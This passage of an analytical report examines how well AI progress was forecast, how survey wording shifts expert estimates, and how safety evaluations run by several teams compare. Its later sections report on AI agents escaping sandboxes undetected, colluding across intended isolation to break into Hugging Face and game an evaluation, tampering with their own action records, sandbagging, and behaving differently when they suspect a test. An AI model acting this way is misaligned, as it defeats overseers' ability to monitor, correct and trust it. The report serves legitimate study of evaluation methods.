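| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard programming problems | Experts 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters about 4% | 5.7% |
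| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

On FrontierMath, only 23% of LEAP's experts had given a middle estimate of 90% or more for 2030, so the score passed most of their estimates about four years early. The programming result is noisier because a score of 33% meant solving only five of 15 problems. Todd also gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025. On time horizons, the three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 agreed closely, but AI nearly reached them before the survey closed. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

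The largest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. Both camps in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had also thought AI was unlikely to solve a problem of this kind by the end of 2030.

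Scoring long-range forecasts early tends to reveal underestimates. If someone predicts a score of 75% for 2030, a higher score in 2026 shows that the forecast was too low, but no score before 2030 can show that it was too high. Forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and the one for AI-assisted work was still too low. The results are related, as they were in the 2022 tournament, so they are better evidence of one large shared error than of five separate ones.

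Todd suggests two causes. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated gains in benchmark scores as if they came in equal steps. If scores keep doubling, a rise from 10% to 20% takes no longer than a rise from 2% to 4%. Other forecasters may have made the same mistakes, which would explain why averaging their answers did not help.

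Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He says events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. His ranking does not hold for every question, since superforecasters expected an eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than experts did.

Superforecasters also expected AI to become good at forecasting the soonest. In Wave 5, panellists predicted when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the institute. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were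 statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. That falls short of beating them, but it came well before any group's median date.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute agrees that the comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. A contest at Metaculus avoided the problem by having people and bots forecast the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals beat every individual bot.

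Forecasters have done better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and Todd found none by October 2026, even though AI's abilities, use and revenue had grown faster than most forecasters predicted. Economists would expect this if new technology takes years to raise productivity. But a delayed large effect would look the same in 2026 as a permanently small one, so the result does not yet favour the economists' modest forecasts for 2050 over the AI experts' higher ones.

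## Survey experiments on question wording

If everyone answers the same question, an organiser can't tell how much its wording affects the answers. To find out, the organiser can write two versions and choose at random who gets which. The two groups should hold similar views on average, so if their answers differ by more than chance would allow, the difference in wording is the cause.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tested question wording with 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They invited everyone they could contact who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before, and about 15% took part. They had run very similar surveys in 2016 and 2022.

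The forecasts are now out of date, but the effects of question wording don't depend on whether they were right. Respondents thought it would be 27 years before AI had an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and it took three years.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked another group when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. The table gives the year in which each group's combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

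| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The dates are puzzling because they put machines mastering every task before machines mastering every occupation. An occupation is either one complicated task or a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The opposite order would be possible if some tasks belong to no occupation. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, by a former employee of AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, reports that Grace meant "task" to be broad enough to cover a whole occupation. The result doesn't show that any one researcher held contradictory views, because nobody answered both questions.

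Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they list several possibilities in the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). One is that only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. For this to explain the gap, the occupations group would have had to expect a disaster that sets AI back by decades, though their question didn't mention one. Respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility, since "full automation of labor" sounds like something that has already happened to the economy.

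Another possibility is that people took tasks to be mental work and occupations to include physical work. However, when the survey asked the occupations group to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77. Many respondents were therefore not thinking mainly of skilled manual jobs.

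The preceding questions may have mattered more. The occupations group first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they had named as one of the last to be automated. To be consistent, they had to date the automation of all occupations no earlier than the automation of that job. Other respondents first considered four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry. The combined forecasts gave most tasks on the list an even chance of being feasible within ten years. These examples could have led respondents to think of "every task" as a long list of small chores.

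The former AI Impacts employee also suspects that the meaning of "task" is the main cause, and suggests a check using the existing data. Grace and colleagues assigned the four tasks at random, so an analyst could see whether people who got harder ones gave later dates for every task.

### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer. Half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within given numbers of years. On the tasks question, the forecast probability reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

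Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the median answers before any processing.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

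If the wording made no difference, the medians would match. If half the respondents expect a 50% chance within 20 years, half should also answer at least 50% when asked how likely it is within 20 years. On the tasks question, the median answer was only 30%.

The same thing happened with a familiar job. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among people who gave years, about 85% expected the chance to reach 50% by then.

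Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used the same two forms to ask when AI systems might have subjective experience, and also gave each person only one form.

### How the choice of analysis changes the dates

The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in five years and a 50% chance in 20. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points to get a probability for every year, then took the mean of these probabilities across people.

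Adamczewski made four changes. He merged the answers about tasks and occupations, weighting them equally. He replaced the mean with the median. He used more flexible curves that pass through all three of a person's points, which the original gamma curves often can't do. He showed the range of individual answers instead of only a confidence interval for the average.

| Analysis | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
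|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Original method, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's figures put the 50% date for occupations at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

The year 2843 results from taking the mean. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0%, 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% for a distant date. The median is 95%, but the mean is 77%, and it can't rise above 80% while one person in five answers 0%. For an earlier date, the mean can be higher than the median. Answers of 0%, 0%, 10%, 90% and 100% have a median of 10% and a mean of 40%. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones than the mean does, which makes the group look more certain.

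Taking the mean of the years instead would be worse. Among people who gave years, the mean time until a 50% chance of automating every occupation was 784,000 years, because a few people entered enormous numbers.

Using the median changed the results a lot, but Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that it was an improvement. He was much more confident in the flexible curves, which made almost no difference. So there is no strong reason to prefer his dates to the originals, and the gap between them is a fair example of non-standard error.

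One argument for merging the two questions is that a single figure would stop writers from choosing the date they prefer. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the date for occupations. But if the two groups understood their questions differently, a merged date of 2073 answers neither question, much as an average of dollar volume and share volume would have described neither in the experiment with trading records.

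All dates this late also rely on extrapolation, because respondents who gave probabilities considered at most the next 50 years, through 2073. The fitted curves assume that everyone thinks full automation will happen eventually. The former AI Impacts employee is comfortable reading "2116" as "maybe never".

The range of individual answers is probably more informative than any of the combined dates. In Adamczewski's merged results, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Some of that spread comes from the wording, since the results combine answers from people who saw different versions of the question. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable rather than say that the experts disagree.

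### Four questions about extinction

Wording affected the answers about extinction less. Every respondent estimated the chance that the long-run effect of AI that can do every task would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Version | Median | Gave at least a 10% chance |
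|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by human inability to control AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

In one comparison, respondents gave extinction from losing control of AI a probability four percentage points higher than extinction from AI advances in general. It can't be more likely, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine, but with these sample sizes, the difference could also be chance.

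In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) argues that a median of at least 5% holds across all four versions. She adds that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that the result was not caused by worried researchers being more likely to respond.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability people gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% both times, but people tend to answer with round numbers, so the median can stay the same even when opinions shift.

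All four versions also combine extinction with other terrible outcomes, and Grace acknowledges that one can't tell from the answers how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote comments about other risks. All four versions required a percentage, so comparing them can't show how people would answer in another format.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it changed that form in a survey of the public that accompanied its 2022 tournament. It first asked 912 college graduates for percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

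The institute then gave the same group examples of known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to answer this time by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower than the first answer. The median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

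The institute had changed two things at once, the form of the answer and the examples, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. In their 2024 interview, Karger told Rodriguez that when the institute removed the rarest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. The examples therefore affected at least some of the answers. To separate the two causes, an organiser would need one group that sees the examples but answers in percentages, and another that answers "1 in X" without examples.

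According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), percentages become awkward below 1% because they need decimals, so frequencies may work better there. But readers can focus on the size of X in "1 in X" figures and think a 1-in-700 chance is higher than a 1-in-500 chance.

The low answers may be no closer to what people believe than the high ones. Someone who picks the lowest number on a list may mean only that the risk is very small. People can use percentages just as loosely. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at about 15%.

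Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed below one in a million, then raised her guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger put the true figure at about 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, but researchers can test different forms of a question in the same way, by asking about unlikely events whose probabilities they already know. Karger said that early results from a few hundred people suggested that some forms produce more accurate answers.

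### Whether experts would react in the same way

A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker than the public's would reduce the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI from 3% to about 0.005%.

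When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the "1 in X" version on experts or superforecasters. In October 2025, Grace knew of only one observation of the effect, in the original survey. Researchers working on LEAP have said the panel will include tests of framing.

Grace gives several reasons to doubt that AI researchers who answer 5% really believe the risk is tiny. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if there were many sincere answers above 10% but few around 5%. Finally, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of other respondents, even though they'd had more time to compare the risk with other unlikely events.

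The argument about whole numbers works well against rounding errors but less well against the possibility that people use a percentage as a label for "unlikely", as Khan may have done, because 5% is a natural choice for that. The comparison with people who had thought more about AI is also imperfect, since people who worry about AI have more reason to think about it. Grace's reasons make it unlikely that the researchers' median is wrong by a factor of hundreds of thousands, but they can't rule out a smaller effect.

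### Forecasting what a panel will say

A carefully designed question can still measure something other than what readers assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. It then asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

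A predicted vote share is different from a probability. If everyone is sure a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning is close to 100%. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, a critic who writes as titotal seems to have played an important role in getting the report corrected.

In the critic's example, a panellist believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The panellist also thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress had been rapid, and with 20% probability if it had not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

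0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

If the panel instead had a 10% chance of choosing wrongly in either case, the result would be 28%. Both figures are higher than the panellist's 23% because the panel has more chances to choose "rapid" wrongly than to reject it wrongly.

The institute had asked for a share of panellists, so the best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress had been rapid, and 20% if it had not. Under squared error, which the institute used, a panellist's best answer is the average share, again 36%. Under absolute error, it is the median share, 20%, because the panellist thinks there is a 77% chance of that result. The critic's own figures, for a panel of 57, were 35% and 20%.

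If panellists had used the same calculation to work out their answers, an average of 23% would imply that they saw only about a 4% chance of rapid progress, or about 16% with the 10% error rate. But few people are likely to do such a calculation during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. Some panellists probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can convert the 23% into a reliable probability.

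The institute corrected its report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question, arguing that although people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, the institute can count the panel's votes and reward accurate forecasts. They added that predicting the panel's verdict makes a stubborn person consider what others will conclude. They also pointed out that the question was one of 18 and that several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings.

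These are good reasons to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability of rapid progress. The critic's solution was to ask for that probability directly and add a second question that the institute can score.

Some critics also objected that even the slowest scenario described a lot of progress, such as AI that could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. One of the report's authors replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. People who disagree this much about what a scenario means could give the same number while expecting different futures.

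The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question of spring 2026 also relied on the panel's judgment, but it asked for a probability, so the answer can't be confused with a share of votes. The answer still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast of how the panel will judge it.

### Which questions resist rewording

Large changes over time held up better than any particular date. Between 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' forecasts moved earlier for both tasks and occupations. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts for tasks, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. But this holds only for large changes. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for every task moved one year earlier while the date for every occupation moved 28 years later, so researchers seemed to have become more optimistic about AI progress on one question and less optimistic on the other.

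Answers to questions about priorities may also be fairly resistant to changes in wording. In 2023, 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it had. Half of all respondents saw an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems, and it made no difference. This small change was only a mild test, but people can probably say whether they want more or less of something without the examples and number formats that distant forecasts depend on.

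Dates for distant milestones are much less stable. Respondents have little experience to guide them, and a question format that doubles the answer adds 17 years to a forecast of 17 years. The same proportional effect would add only two years to a forecast of two years, and it would soon be clear which answer was closer. Precise definitions help too, but they are not enough, since the questions about tasks and occupations both had written definitions and the answers were still 69 years apart.

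Exact probabilities of very unlikely events are the least reliable. In all four versions of the question, most AI researchers gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, so it is reasonable to conclude that they don't dismiss the risk when they answer in percentages. These answers are not enough for a cost-benefit calculation that needs to distinguish 5% from 0.005%, because nobody has shown that experts would give similar probabilities in another format.

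## Safety evaluations carried out by more than one team

Safety evaluations test AI systems directly for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour, whereas surveys record what people believe about AI. Developers run most of these tests on their own models, so agreement from an outside team can make the results more credible. How much more credible depends on what the outside team did, and people often use "independent" for three different designs.

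| Design | What the second team does | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-analysis | Analyses the same records of a model's behaviour | Mistakes in the analysis, and conclusions that depend on analytic choices | Faults in the tests or the records |
| Retest | Tests the same model again | Results that depend on one team's tests or settings | Faults that both sets of tests share |
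| Review | Assesses another team's published claims | Claims that go beyond the evidence | Anything the first team left out |

A result from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, shows how a re-analysis could change a finding. The institute tested whether models could get out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45% of its attempts in the weakest sandbox, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of its runs, and the institute left those out. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, counting them would reduce the figure to about 16% (0.36 × 45%). That figure would measure how often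 the model gets out when asked to, rather than how often it succeeds when it tries.

Disagreement between two tests is harder to explain than disagreement between two analyses of the same test, because the tests may also differ in many other ways, such as the strength of the sandbox, the instructions or the version of the model.

### Looking for a flaw that the organisers planted

An auditing game is a safety evaluation in which the organisers train a flaw into a model and ask other people to find it. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they can check what each team reports. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to secretly pursue an objective and asked separate teams to find it.

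In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of another such game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The paper evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

Teams in an auditing game examine the same model but may have different levels of access. If one team can search the training data and another can only prompt the model, a difference in their results may reflect access rather than skill. A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training, so success in a game doesn't guarantee success on a real model.

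### Two rival companies test each other's models

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's publicly available models. They used simulated situations to see how the models handled misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with a user). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic also tested OpenAI's models for whistleblowing.

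Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models tested seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

The two companies also agreed that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), while general chat models were more open to misuse. But VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* names o4-mini as one of the resistant models, and Techzine lists it among those more willing to help with misuse. These reports can both be true, because a model may resist attempts to trick it and still comply when someone plainly asks for something harmful.

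Rival companies have little reason to flatter each other, which makes the favourable results more believable. But each company was about to have its own models judged by the other, which could have made it less critical.

### Government institutes test the same agents

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes and similar offices, ran its third joint exercise in 2025. Nine members took part: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the main aim was to learn how to test AI agents, rather than to measure how safe particular models were.

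Half of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The institutes gave the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages to a larger agent, Model A, and a smaller one, Model B. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but either contained a hidden malicious instruction, for example in a file the agent had to read, or were easy to carry out unsafely.

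Singapore ran the main tests once and sent the results to the other institutes, which graded the languages they knew. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grades for English. The design was therefore closer to a re-analysis, divided by language, than to nine independent retests.

| Share of tasks handled safely | English | French | Farsi | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
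| Model A | 57% | 51% | 47% | 33% to 57% |
| Model B | 24% | 35% | 21% | 14% to 35% |

Model A was safer than Model B in every language, but the effect of language differed between the two agents. English was the safest language for Model A but not for Model B. The gap between the agents also varied widely by type of risk, which the overall rates don't show. In French, the two agents did almost equally well on fraud (44% and 45%), but Model A did much better on sensitive information (57% and 24%).

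Chance could explain some of the gaps between languages. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points. A low score could also come from a bad translation or from stricter graders, since different people graded different languages. Even in English, Model A's pass rate is 57% in Canada's section of the report and 60% in France's. The two institutes may have differed in how they treated responses that nobody could classify.

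The definition of a safe response caused another problem. An agent passed a test containing a hidden malicious instruction if the attack didn't succeed, whatever the reason, but failed an ambiguous harmless task if it couldn't operate the tools. Incompetence could therefore count as safe on one task and unsafe on another. Both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team attributed this to the agents' difficulty following instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe in that language as their abilities improved.

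### How the choice of grader changed the results

The institutes also had two language models grade every response. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Both models were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin Chinese they were stricter. For instance, when an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, some human graders failed it, while an AI grader passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

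The human grades were an imperfect standard because annotators sometimes disagreed about the same response. For example, they differed over whether it was acceptable to send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of data leakage during routine tasks, when nobody is attacking the agent. They cite the inconsistency between human and automated grades in the third exercise as one reason for it. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the question as whether agents can complete common multi-step tasks correctly without leaking sensitive data, so an agent that leaks nothing because it never finishes would not count as a success.

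### How test settings changed the results

In the other half of the third exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office measured how well two open models, E and F, solved cybersecurity puzzles. They agreed on a baseline and then each changed different settings, including temperature (which controls how random a model's output is) and the limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

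| What the institutes changed | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| The set of puzzles (Intercode or the harder Cybench) | Larger than any other effect |
| Temperature | Higher settings reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F's |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Wording of the agent's instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |

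The small effects are reassuring, since two teams that choose slightly different instructions may still get similar results. But Seah and colleagues tested only two alternative sets of instructions, and their confidence intervals were wide. They also contradict themselves about which model is sensitive to temperature. Two of their analyses found that it was Model E, but their final recommendations name Model F.

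Two teams can also use the same temperature and still test the models differently. Model F had additional settings that limited how varied its output could be, which may be why changing the temperature made so little difference.

On Intercode, Model E solved 49% of the puzzles in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model F did so for 57%. A second team that gave each agent only one attempt could easily have got different results on many individual puzzles. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts, but only a little over the next five.

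Some puzzles had faults that would have affected every team that used them. One puzzle's instructions named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved these puzzles in other ways, but the success rates may be too low. The institutes found these faults, which a comparison of success rates across teams would not have revealed, by reading the records of what the agents had done.

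### Checking the claims about Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence, including about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, and traced much of the disagreement to two causes.

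The first cause was that people were discussing different models. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger version in April. The other cause was that both models had scored near the maximum on many of the tests, which left little room for them to differ. Newer, harder tests showed a large gap.

Epoch AI estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in exploiting known weaknesses, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The whole interval for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend, so the evidence for a jump is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

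The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Across 21 organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them, so some of the increase may have come from more searching rather than a more capable model. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

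Epoch AI collected scores published by developers, benchmark creators and others rather than testing the model itself. Its sources included UK AISI, which had tested the model separately. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also concluded that the model was a step up from earlier ones. That retest supports Anthropic's claim, but it is not independent of Epoch AI's estimate, which includes its results. Epoch AI's review was mainly useful for separating two abilities that Anthropic had announced together and showing that the evidence for one was much stronger.

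Epoch AI also had to correct for a fault in ExploitGym, one of the newer benchmarks. Its developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of its tasks could be solved, so even a perfect agent would score far below 100%. Epoch AI rescaled the scores and found that its conclusions held for any true ceiling of 50% or higher. The impossible tasks had more serious consequences at OpenAI.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face break-in

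In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on site studying what the agents had done. The researchers analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. They seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

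OpenAI published its own account of the incident, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR's investigation was a separate analysis of records from the same incident. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The two accounts are broadly consistent on timing. OpenAI put the height of the attack between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR found that the agents' messages peaked on 11 July. This agreement adds little evidence, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and used METR's findings in its own analysis.

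OpenAI also decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and could remove confidential information from the published text. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

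One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, argued that nobody should call the investigation independent, while another thought it much better than having only the company's account. The investigators couldn't query the internal model that had done most of the damage. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, an estimated 95% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The agents' records largely show what they did, but the lack of access made it harder to determine why. The investigators would have needed to run experiments on the model to find out whether the agents would have behaved differently in another situation.

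Access improved as the investigation went on. The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more complete records. Someone reviewing a finished report usually can't fill gaps in the evidence this way.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the records that METR evaluated, an agent had made one of its actions look like another, though always on a small scale. Even if many teams read such a record, they could all wrongly conclude that the agent took the action shown.

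The analysts were another possible source of shared error. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, mostly running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered a small minority of the attackers. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators asked another AI analyst to check, and it made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. METR saw no evidence that either had understated the problem on purpose.

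METR has called for companies to log such incidents and examine the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers lead, or at least review, these investigations.

### Models that suspect they are being tested

Two teams that share no data, staff or methods can still make the same mistake if the model behaves differently whenever it detects that it is being tested. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes two ways this could mislead testers. A model might hide an ability (sandbagging), or it might act more safely and cooperatively than it would in ordinary use.

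Models already showed signs of such awareness in the government institutes' 2025 exercise. When tested in English, Model A seemed to realise at least twice that it was in a simulation, and Model B at least five times. Awareness has since become much more common. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

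Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models. Using models from several developers would therefore not remove this source of shared error.

A model can raise the possibility that it is being tested and still behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't show that UK AISI's results were wrong. Experiments that change what the model believes are more informative. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to elicit cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate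 only from 57% to 53%.

Ten teams that all used the version with the extra line would probably have agreed on a rate of about 7%. Both figures may differ from the rate in ordinary use, because the model may have suspected it was being tested even without the line.

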